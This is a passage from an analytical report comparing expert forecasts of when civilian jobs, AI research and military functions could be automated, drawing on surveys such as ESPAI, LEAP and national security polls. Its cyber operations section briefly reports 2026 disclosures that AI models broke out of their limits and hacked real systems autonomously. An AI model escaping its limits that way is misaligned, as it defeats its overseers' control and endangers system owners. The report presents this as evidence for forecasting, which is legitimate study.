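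Both definitions include decision-making, so resistance would explain the gap only if "all occupations" made respondents think of bosses and politicians and "all tasks" did not. That is plausible, but when respondents named the last job to become automatable, management ranked only fourth among the categories they suggested, well behind computing and science. Some may have kept their discomfort to themselves or not noticed it, and AI Impacts did not ask for their reasons.

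Respondents were told to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, which should have made resistance less important. Someone who thought that only a person can properly be a judge or a general could set those jobs aside, which would make their forecast for FAOL earlier.

The contrast between well-specified tasks and whole jobs best fits the survey's other answers, and asking about named jobs probably added to its effect. Respondents confusing feasibility with adoption may also have contributed. The difficulty of physical work and the missing sentence about disruption look less important. This ranking relies on indirect comparisons between different questions.

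### One date or two

Adamczewski pooled the answers to both questions, which gave a combined median of 2073. More people answered the question about tasks, so Adamczewski resampled the occupation answers until both questions had equal weight.

One practical reason to pool the answers about tasks and occupations is that people remember a single headline number, and if the survey supplies two, writers can pick the one that suits them. Adamczewski also points out that Grace and colleagues already combine answers to questions that fix a year with answers to questions that fix a probability, and these differ considerably too. Anyone who objects to pooling tasks with occupations should, to be consistent, also object to that.

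The combined figures also show little agreement. The middle half of the fitted forecasts ran from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski concedes that part of this spread may come from the wording, so one could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

Pooling makes sense if the gap is mostly an accident of wording. But if the HLMI group was thinking of instructions and the FAOL group of whole jobs, the two dates describe different events, and 2073 is a forecast of neither. The FAOL answers, though unstable, would then be more relevant to when workers could become dispensable, because workers aren't dispensable while employers need them to decide what the machines should do.

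### Using the gap to order the three domains

The survey's dates of 2047 and 2116 are both about feasibility, so they do not support any interval between military automation and labor automation. An analyst could infer a gap of more than half a century by assuming that machines will be able to do everything by 2047, that armies will adopt them quickly because they fear their rivals, and that civilian employers will take until 2116. But if everyone had expected a seventy-year delay, the 10% date for FAOL would also have moved seventy years, from 2027 to 2097, and the survey puts it at 2037.

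The gap is more useful as a warning against comparing forecasts about tasks with forecasts about whole occupations. Security analysts often discuss tasks, such as identifying targets, whereas labor forecasts may refer to occupations. If one forecaster gave a date for machines that can identify targets and another gave a date for machines that can replace every civil servant, the army would probably appear to be automated decades before government administration. Some of that lead could exist only because the first forecast is about a task and the second is about an occupation. A fair comparison would match tasks with tasks, such as identifying targets and checking tax returns, or jobs with jobs, such as infantry soldiers and tax inspectors.

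The FAOL group expected some common jobs to become automatable decades before the last ones, so in their view labor automation is a long process without a single date. Armies and government offices could become automatable at any point during it, so the three domains may overlap instead of following one another.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

AI Impacts could test several of these explanations at once by varying the question in three ways. Half the respondents would be asked about tasks and half about occupations. Some would first consider four examples and name the hardest case they could think of, and others would go straight to the main question. Some would receive the instruction about undisturbed science and others would not. Covering every combination would take eight versions, each with about 310 respondents if as many people took part as answered the two questions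 in 2023.

If the lead-in caused the gap, the task and occupation dates should be close together whenever both groups received the same kind of lead-in. If the instruction about science caused it, the gap should close when everyone receives that instruction. If the gap remained in every matched pair, the cause would have to be what people take "task" and "occupation" to mean.

To test whether respondents confuse feasibility with adoption, researchers could ask some of them for two dates, one for when machines could do all the work and one for when machines will actually be doing it. If people had been mixing the two, their feasibility date should move earlier once they can give the adoption date separately. The difference between the two dates would also be a forecast of the adoption lag, which the present survey lacks. Other groups could give dates for all desk jobs, to test the explanation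 based on physical work, or for all jobs without authority over other people, to test the one based on machines in charge.

An easier test would be to ask the same person about both tasks and occupations, then show them their two answers together. Anyone who had put occupations later could change an answer or explain the difference. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical from round to round to track changes in opinion, so without a change like this, another survey would probably reproduce the gap without explaining it.

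## Which civilian work forecasters expect to be automated first

The date of full labor automation depends on the last occupation to be automated. Most people would lose their bargaining power earlier, when machines could do their particular job, so the order of occupations matters more to them than the date of full automation. Forecasters have given dates for a few individual jobs and for office work as a whole. They expect some routine work to be automated early and AI research very late, but recent evidence casts doubt on the forecast for AI research.

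### From sales staff to AI researchers

In the 2023 ESPAI round, respondents expected retail salespeople to become automatable first, then truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers. The years in the table are approximate because Grace and colleagues plot them on a chart without printing the numbers. The table also shows how much the expected wait changed between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, based on the trimmed average answers of respondents who were given fixed probabilities.

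| Occupation | 50% chance of being automatable | Change in the wait since 2022 | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail salesperson | around 2033 | 3.5 years shorter | 1.0 to 5.9 years shorter |
| Truck driver | mid-2030s | almost none | 2.7 years longer to 2.4 shorter |
| Surgeon | after 2050 | 5.9 years shorter | 0.3 to 11.6 years shorter |
| AI researcher | later than surgeon | 21.8 years shorter | 8.6 to 35.1 years shorter |

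The respondents therefore expected sales staff and drivers to lose their leverage some fifteen years before surgeons, or earlier still.

The forecast for AI researchers is the least reliable of the four. The expected wait shrank by about 22 years between two surveys held little more than a year apart, and respondents skipped the fixed-probabilities version of this question more often than any other. The longer trend is also odd, because over the seven years from 2016 respondents' dates moved later for salespeople, truck drivers and surgeons but earlier for AI researchers, their own occupation.

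None of the four is an ordinary office job, although clerks do much of the work of both companies and governments. The closest substitute among the survey's 39 tasks is running a telephone banking service as well as human operators do, including handling one-off requests such as ordering a replacement card, without annoying customers more than people do. Respondents expected this within ten years. Automating a bank clerk's whole job could take longer, because the question covered only work done on the phone and required only that a lab be able to build the system within a year.

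### The jobs respondents expected to go last

Respondents also named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and Grace and colleagues sorted the answers by the categories of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The most common category was computing and mathematics with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment, sports and media with 39.

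No manual trade is in the top five. The AI researchers who answered this question mostly did not name jobs such as plumbing or electrical work, although people often say these will outlast office jobs because robots are clumsy. More than half of the answers in the top five categories were for computing, mathematics or science, where people mainly work at desks or in laboratories.

Respondents may know how hard their own work is. They may also overrate its difficulty, as people in most professions probably do, and a panel of surgeons might have produced a different list. The order of the questions could also have pushed them towards naming AI research. The form AI Impacts (2022) used for the previous round asked about four occupations, starting with truck driver and ending with AI researcher. It then immediately asked respondents to name an occupation that would be automated last, when they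 had just been thinking about AI research.

A more serious reason to put AI research late in the order is that machines able to do it could speed up the automation of everything else, so many remaining jobs might follow within a few years. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about a similar argument, that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

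The four dates may not be independent forecasts, because automating AI research earlier than expected could bring the others forward, including those for jobs that need robots. Respondents expected surgeons to become automatable before AI researchers, so they expected human researchers, helped by machines, to solve surgery first. If AI research is automated first, surgeons will probably also become automatable earlier than respondents forecast.

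### AI agents at OpenAI

Three years after the survey, AI companies are measuring how much of their own research AI agents can do. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, presents the company's measurements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. They cover tasks that OpenAI's researchers handed to agents, and a task counts as a success only if no human stepped in.

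| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both kinds of work belong to the same occupation, so a single success rate for a job can hide large differences between its tasks.

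These rates also don't measure the share of an AI researcher's work that can be automated, because researchers choose what to delegate and are likely to keep the tasks they expect an agent to botch. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so some of the improvement since March could come from better delegation instead of better agents. The company also estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and an error in that estimate could put a task in the wrong row of the table.

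Deciding what to work on remains mostly a human job. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers an earlier set of OpenAI figures, describes agents that spend most of their time on coding, evaluations, troubleshooting and monitoring, and very little on high-level planning. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They looked at a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited those to people. But they said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development".

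The researchers value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents. Although hypothetical, this was close to a direct question about whether colleagues are more dispensable than the agents.

Anthropic, another AI company, uses a different measure: the share of its AI research and development led by its model Claude. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, which is a reason to treat the number with some caution.

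METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the earlier pace. If the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, although Cotra calls that extrapolation naive.

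A date after 2050 now looks far too late for much of AI researchers' work, given that agents doubled their success rate on half-day assignments in seven months. The survey's ranking of AI researchers after surgeons is therefore its weakest result about single occupations. The agents' progress does not prove that the whole occupation will be automatable soon. People still choose the research questions, which fits the contrast between well-specified tasks and whole jobs.

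### A panel that answers every month

AI Impacts surveys a new group of researchers every year or more. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) returns to the same people, so the Forecasting Research Institute can see whether individuals change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The panel also includes a sample of the general public and, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters.

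LEAP's early questions were mostly about the use of AI. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, compared with about 4% in late 2024. This is a forecast of adoption, which ESPAI lacks, but it doesn't show how many workers AI will replace. The hours a lawyer spends drafting letters with AI count towards the 18% even if the lawyer keeps the job.

The panel has since answered groups of questions, which the institute calls waves, on robotics, the economy, security and AI research. In the AI research wave, the institute wanted to know whether AI that improves AI could lead to an explosion of capabilities (Forecasting Research Institute, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*). The ESPAI respondents disagreed about much the same argument.

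### Opinions about opinions

The institute misdescribed one of LEAP's first results. It had written three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid, and reported that experts gave the rapid one a 23% chance. The panelists had actually predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened by 2030.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes this step. A forecast that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" is a forecast about opinions. Someone might be sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid, because the scenarios are long and people will weigh the parts differently. That person would answer 23% while giving rapid progress a probability of zero.

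The answer does put a limit on one related probability. If 23% is the average share someone expects, the chance that more than half of the panel chooses "rapid" can be no higher than

$$\frac{0.23}{0.5} = 0.46$$

since anything above 46% would by itself push the average share over 23%. The chance of a majority could therefore be anywhere from zero to nearly one half. Readers who took the published figure as a probability had no way of knowing where in that range the experts would have put it.

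Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, show that the institute revised the announcement and its report after the criticism. A better description makes the reporting of the result accurate, but it can't supply the missing probability, because the institute had not asked for one.

The critical post also objects to the slow scenario, the lowest option available. It includes household robots that can deal with dishes, which some experts doubt will be common by 2030. Anyone who expected less progress still had to choose this scenario. This problem is smaller than the first, but it means that "slow" covers everything from no progress at all to the progress the scenario describes.

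### Office work by the middle of the century

In April and May 2026 the institute avoided the confusion by asking about a definite event. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

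The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

The experts' dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not happen this century, which news reports could easily miss by writing "experts expect AGI by 2050". Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 to account for it gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with 50% reached around 2057. This is approximate because it treats the panel's medians as one person's answers, but the shift of about seven years in the 50% date, from 2050 to 2057, should be roughly right.

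The 2050 date is close to the 2047 date for HLMI in ESPAI mostly by coincidence, because the two questions describe different events.

| | HLMI (ESPAI, 2023) | AGI (LEAP, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task | 90% of useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard | Better than human workers | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in 2025 |
| Cost | Cheaper than human workers | Up to five times the cost of human labor |
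| Event | Machines could do the work | Most panelists agree that a system on sale can do it |
| Assumption | No major disruption to science | It happens before 2100 |

LEAP's version is easier to meet in some ways, because it leaves out physical jobs such as electrician and cleaner, allows AI to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and accepts a machine that costs more than the person. It is harder to meet in other ways, because a company has to sell the system and most of a panel has to agree that it is AGI. Experts have argued about the meaning of AGI for years, and many of them might still refuse the label after the definition had, on a plain reading, been met. The published answers don't show how much time the panelists allowed for that.

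The cost requirement matters most for workers' power. An employer has little reason to replace an accountant with a system that costs five times as much, so LEAP's AGI could arrive while nearly every office worker still had a job and could still threaten to quit. HLMI requires machines to be cheaper than human workers, so it is closer to the point where employers could do without people.

The same LEAP wave also suggests that forecasters separate tasks from whole occupations. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the public said 2037. The superforecasters' date for office work as a whole was 2047, about two decades after their date for the software tasks. Some of that gap must come from the wider range of occupations in office work, and it is much smaller than the seventy-year gap in ESPAI.

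### What economists expect to happen to jobs

A forecast of when capable machines will arrive does not show how many people would stop working. To estimate that, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. They found the economists among people who publish on AI, speakers at major AI conferences and the faculty of leading departments.

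They also used three scenarios for 2030, which resemble LEAP's:

- **Slow:** AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of five days, robots wash dishes as fast as people, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers, and robots can assist in any home or factory.

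An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenarios describe what AI can do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties could delay its use. They asked for a real probability of each scenario, so their results don't share the flaw in LEAP's first report. On average, economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61.4%.

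Respondents then forecast the labor force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which is now 62% in the United States. Without assuming any scenario, they expected small declines, largely due to an aging population. Under the rapid scenario, experts expected the rate to fall to 55% by 2050 and attributed about half of the drop, or roughly 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

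That is a small number for such an extreme scenario, in which machines have been able for twenty years to do all clerical work as cheaply as people do it now. A fall of seven points means that about one worker in nine leaves the labor force, and about one in eighteen leaves because of AI. The forecasters evidently expect employers to be slow to adopt the machines, displaced workers to find other jobs, or both. The participation rate could also understate job losses, because people who lose their jobs and look for new ones still count as part of the labor force.

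Economists gave similar answers. For the rapid scenario, they forecast the same 55% labor force participation, annual economic growth of 3.5%, and that the richest tenth of households would increase their share of wealth to 80%. All of these have precedents in US history. Participation, for instance, was at that level before women entered the workforce in large numbers. The economists also preferred policies that make sense only if plenty of work remains. Of those surveyed, 71.8% supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 13.7% supported a job guarantee.

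Karger and colleagues found that the long-run forecasts varied more because forecasters disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Better measurements of AI progress, such as OpenAI's, would therefore resolve only the smaller part of this disagreement.

This is hard to reconcile with the worry that workers will soon become dispensable. The forecasters may be extrapolating from earlier technologies, which never outperformed people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Or they may be right, and a country can have machines able to do most work while most adults still have jobs. In that case, workers would lose bargaining power before they lost their income, because an employer who could replace them would have less to fear from a strike.

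Employment data may already show which workers are affected first. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the US occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers and less exposed fields saw little change. Wages in the exposed occupations rose at the same time, which, as Karger and colleagues note, would fit firms using fewer but more experienced workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar early-career decline, but it was not strongly linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted generative AI, so something else may be causing part of it. If AI is the cause, it is affecting the newest workers in an occupation first, as employers keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. Surveys that ask when whole occupations will be "fully automatable" do not measure this effect.

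### How far manual work lags behind

LEAP's AGI question leaves out manual work, and the three scenarios in Karger and colleagues' survey each combine progress in robotics with progress in office software. Respondents who expected fast progress in software but slow progress in robotics had to pick the scenario that fitted best overall. Neither result therefore measures how long after office work forecasters expect manual work to be automated.

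The ESPAI task forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much later manual work will be automated than computer work. In 2023 AI Impacts added several tasks that machines must complete without further human input. Respondents expected machines to be able to build a website that handles payments by 2028 and to install the electrical wiring in a new home by about 2040. Both tasks are skilled, paid work, but respondents expected the manual one to be automated about twelve years later.

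It seems reasonable to expect skilled manual work to be automated about a decade after routine office work, but the respondents did not expect all desk jobs to be automated before all manual ones. They thought a complete machine learning study, all of it done at a computer, would become automatable about two years after the wiring. They expected laundry folding and most of the desk tasks to be automatable within ten years, and truck drivers, who work with their hands and eyes, to become automatable at least fifteen years before AI researchers.

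The dates for simple manual work are also uncertain. In a survey from 2020 and 2021, cited in the critical post on LEAP, experts predicted that 47% of the time spent washing dishes could be automated within ten years. It is unclear what this figure means. If it means that a person still does the other half, then dishwashing, which many people already leave partly to a machine, would be only half automated around 2030, two years after AI is expected to be able to build a payment website from scratch.

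## What experts forecast for military automation

Armed forces employ people for both desk work and manual work, so AI could replace some of them long before others. Intelligence analysts study images on a screen, while infantry soldiers climb stairs, search rooms and carry the wounded. In between, officers select targets, hackers break into enemy networks, operators fly drones, drivers and mechanics keep everyone supplied, and commanders direct them all.

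Few experts have forecast when machines will take over any military work. Some forecasts give dates for general AI that could do the desk work and for weapons that kill without human approval. There appear to be no public forecasts with dates for supplying an army or holding a town without soldiers.

### Dates borrowed from general AI

In the spring and summer of 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people who work on US national security. Most (87%) had served in the US government, and the median respondent had spent ten years there. Of those surveyed, 63% expected "AGI-like" systems by 2032 and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence following about five years later.

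Each respondent gave three years, one each for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. To show how uncertain the group was, the analysts fitted a curve to each person's three dates, then repeatedly drew a respondent at random and a year from that respondent's curve. They redrew any year before 2026. A few people with very late dates stretch the group's curve far into the future, as also happens with the averaged curves in ESPAI.

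Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their dates are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project's model and a forecasting question about "weakly general" AI. But LEAP's superforecasters gave a median date of 2047 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. LEAP's demanding definition of AGI probably explains some of the fifteen-year difference, and recruitment may explain some too. The researchers invited 350 people through professional networks and took suggestions from participants, and they acknowledge that people who consider AI an important policy issue may be overrepresented.

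Even if AGI arrives in 2032, these respondents would not necessarily expect an automated army that year. They thought the main obstacles to military AI were human and institutional: staff who know little about AI, badly organized data and slow procurement.

Military planners also take dates from civilian forecasters. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Exploring the Future Operating Environment* (2024), a US defense paper about the years 2035 to 2050, cites a forecast that a stronger form of AGI will arrive in 2032, 4.3 years after "weak" AGI. The stronger form includes proprioception, the sense of where one's own body is, which a robot soldier would need. The paper also uses "Human Level Machine Intelligence", a term from surveys of AI experts, as another name for weak AGI. ESPAI's similarly named HLMI sets a far higher standard, so a planner who equated it with weak AGI would misread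 AI researchers' forecasts.

Foresight surveys cover broader topics. For the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* (2025), 357 strategists and foresight specialists answered questions about the world in 2035, including questions about war and technological disruption. The next edition, *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), extended the horizon to 2036. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) reports expectations about who will have the most advanced AI in 2035 and how it will be governed. The experts agreed on little except that governments are failing to keep up. Forecasts of how likely a war is, or which country will lead in AI, do not show how many soldiers that country would still need.

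In an older University of Hamburg study, *Forecasting the Future Impact of Emerging Technologies on International Stability* (2022), 30 experts forecast how twelve technologies would develop in the United States, Russia and China until 2040, and scored their possible effects. Treating the countries separately was sensible, because the first army to automate a function may not be American. But the experts answered before most of today's AI systems existed. Their impact scores also don't indicate when a technology will arrive, and one that arrives early may not replace anyone.

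### Cyber operations

Paul Scharre, a security analyst and former US Army Ranger, expects cyber operations to adopt AI faster than any other part of warfare. He argued in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that physical warfare depends on logistics, while cyberwarfare moves at machine speed and takes place on computers, where AI already operates.

Cyberattacks can be improved and spread faster than drone attacks. An AI agent looking for a flaw in a program can try an attack, read the error message and try again within seconds. If the attack works, copying the agent to a thousand servers takes minutes. An engineer improving a drone has to build it, fly it, collect the wreckage and change the production line, and then somebody has to drive the new drones to the front.

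Events in 2026 support the first half of Scharre's argument. In July and August, several AI developers and testers disclosed that models had broken out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues conclude that the incidents showed AI hacking autonomously from start to finish. Some cyberattacks therefore no longer need a human operator, and a forecast of when that will happen would be out of date.

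Besides breaking into networks, a military cyber unit chooses which ones are worth entering, may stay hidden in them for months, and needs a decision about when to cause damage and risk retaliation. There appear to be no dated forecasts for automating all of this work. Among the security practitioners, 90% rated AI-assisted discovery and use of software flaws a critical or high risk. The practitioners also expected AI to favor attackers before defenders.

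In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly, and to $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Much of that money would go to fraudsters using deepfakes and personalized messages, so the figures are a poor guide to military hacking.

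Scharre also gives a reason why even cyber units might be slow to adopt AI. AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defense budget, and Scharre describes the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition", won by the country whose military culture best absorbs the technology. If a headquarters takes a month to authorize an attack on a power grid, an agent that can carry it out in an afternoon is of little use.

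### Intelligence analysis and target selection

The AGI question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to LEAP indirectly covers intelligence analysts, because their work is mainly non-physical. The median expert's date was 2050, but that date depends on the hardest desk job, so analysts could become replaceable well before then. There seems to be no separate forecast for them.

Governments are moving quickly to give analysts AI. Practitioners surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues saw the biggest opportunities in intelligence and cybersecurity, and 87% agreed that AI can infer sensitive information from public data. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon to supply leading AI models to analysts and fighting units faster.

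Fake evidence could keep human analysts employed for longer. In July 2026 Google briefly released a tool that let anyone create false satellite images in Google Earth. Within a day, pictures appeared that seemed to show fires on Kharg Island, the site of Iran's main oil terminal. Practitioners worried that intelligence agencies would lose confidence in photographs and intercepted signals. AI may become good at spotting such fakes, but a president deciding whether to go to war over a photograph might still want a person to vouch for it.

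Targeting has become much faster. In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is about one target every 86 seconds. If ten officers had split the approvals equally and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target.

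One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, officers had the power to stop the strike but trusted the system or lacked the time to check it.

Maven is strong evidence that an army at war will use software for much of its search for targets. It is weak evidence that an army can do without soldiers, because people still had to fuel, arm and launch the weapons, and any of them could in principle have refused. An army that strikes ten times as many targets may even need more people to load munitions.

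### Weapons without an operator

The clearest dated forecast about armed forces comes from Metaculus (2025), a public forecasting platform. Forecasters there predicted when any member of the G-20, a group of large economies, would deploy AI weapons that can kill without human approval. Their median date was May 2031, with a 25% chance by late April 2029, a 75% chance by July 2037, and a 7.4% chance that it would take until after January 2050.

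Only 17 people had contributed to that forecast, so a few new participants could move it by years. The date also depends heavily on what counts as fully autonomous. Some warships have long carried guns with an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles, so under a loose definition the event has arguably already happened. A stricter definition might require a weapon that searches a city for people and decides which of them to kill.

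The question is about fielding, so it measures adoption, which ESPAI leaves out. It also requires only one country to field one kind of system. Suppose that five countries each had a 13% chance of doing so by 2031, and that their decisions were independent. The chance that at least one of them would is

$$1 - 0.87^5 \approx 0.50$$

The median can therefore be 2031 even if each of those countries will probably hold back. Comparing that date with ESPAI's 2116 would mean comparing the first military system with the last civilian occupation to be automated.

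LEAP's wave on security and geopolitics, which preceded its AGI questions in spring 2026, is the most likely place to find its panel's views on armed forces. Military systems came up again in May and June, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and superforecasters gave it 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it happens by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by 2035 for experts.

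Panelists most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Military systems must therefore account for only part of the 31%, and that part includes accidents with weapons under human command. The 31% is a forecast of harm, which armies could cause long before they stopped needing operators.

US policy is moving both toward and away from military automation. The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons. A few months earlier, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recount, Anthropic's contract talks with the Pentagon had broken down over autonomous targeting and domestic mass surveillance. Members of Congress then introduced three bills to write similar limits into law. The dispute also shows that a government with fewer soldiers may depend on AI companies,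 which can refuse orders as soldiers can, at least until the government finds another supplier.

### What war speeds up

Scharre expects logistics to slow the automation of physical warfare, but a serious counterargument is that war itself removes the obstacles. In peacetime, an army can spend years testing a drone without the delay doing much visible harm. An army that loses soldiers every day may accept a drone that fails half the time, and it can test the next version in combat.

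Ukraine has adopted uncrewed weapons very quickly since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. In the Aspen Security Forum's *Power, Security, and Influence in the AI Era*, a speaker who often visits the country says it has a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, a drone platoon in every company and a drone battalion in every brigade. Ukraine's top commander told the speaker that his forces had used almost 7,000 drones the day before.

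The war also produces data that no peacetime army can collect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a July 2026 investigation by three news organizations into military cooperation between Russia and China, which included a proposal to trade Russian combat data for Chinese AI. Ukrainian intelligence believes the exchange has already improved a Russian drone now in use. Such exchanges could also speed up military automation in countries that are at peace.

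A drone platoon needs soldiers too, but it moves them from the trench to a control screen, perhaps a few kilometers back, and they can still choose to stop. Ukraine wants to go further. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its deputy prime minister, told the *Guardian* that "we strive for full autonomy". *Militaries are going autonomous but will AI lead to new wars* quotes the remark and cites an assessment that Ukraine was actively pursuing fully autonomous forces but that the war had not yet produced a fully autonomous battlefield.

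Logistics also still matters. The speaker at Aspen expected Ukraine to produce 3.5 million unmanned systems. At 7,000 a day, they would last 500 days, and factories would have to keep replacing them throughout the war.

Scharre's argument and the opposing one can both be right, because they concern different delays. War removes caution, slow procurement and lengthy testing, but it does little to shorten the time needed to build factories or develop a robot that can work in a ruined building. The US practitioners thought the main constraints were human and institutional, the kind that war removes. If they are right, a large war could bring military automation forward by years, and the dates in any forecast that assumed peace would be too late.

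Without a war, militaries may keep their old habits. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that the Pentagon has struggled for decades to turn promising prototypes, from cloud computing to swarming drones, into equipment that units use. When they asked practitioners about gaps in the defense against AI threats, 59% named speed of response, and one practitioner wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still".

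### Supplies and control of ground

For military logistics, the most relevant forecasts are about civilian work. ESPAI's respondents expected truck drivers to become automatable in the mid-2030s. Military drivers do a similar job, but on worse roads and with mines, jammed navigation signals and enemy attacks. However, an army may accept more crashes than a haulage firm would, especially if nobody is in the cab. It's unclear which difference matters more, so the civilian date is a rough guide at best.

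Besides driving, logistics requires mechanics to repair engines in the field and crews to load shells and change batteries. Switching to drones adds to this work at first, because thousands of small machines need charging, arming and repairing. An army could therefore automate much of its firepower while becoming more dependent on its technicians.

Automating the control of ground is probably further off. A drone can kill someone at a crossroads from the air, but holding the crossroads means checking papers, searching cars and calming a crowd without shooting anyone. ESPAI's respondents did not expect robots to be able to wire a new home until about 2040, and an empty house is a much easier place to work than an occupied city. This conclusion is inferred from comparing the two tasks, and it would be wrong if robots turned out to be surprisingly good.

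Ground control also matters most to whether rulers need soldiers. A government can bombard a foreign country with very few people, but to prevent unrest in its own capital it has traditionally needed thousands of armed people willing to stand in the street. Neither the 2031 forecast nor the speed of Maven indicates when machines could replace them.

### Command and nuclear weapons

The military risk that practitioners ranked highest was AI that speeds up decisions beyond what human commanders can follow. If both sides let software propose each move within seconds, an officer who stops to check a proposal may lose the battle, so officers will learn to approve what they are shown. They would formally remain in command and could still refuse a proposal, but would lose most of their influence over events.

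Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so respondents disagreed widely. The question covers all AI and, like the AGI dates, the answers are not a forecast for military command.

On what AI should be allowed to do, they agreed far more. The table shows support for proposed limits.

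| Proposed limit | Support |
|---|---|
| Only a human may decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI should not control nuclear command systems autonomously | 89% |
| Ban on autonomous military action | 70% |
| Ban on autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| Ban on autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
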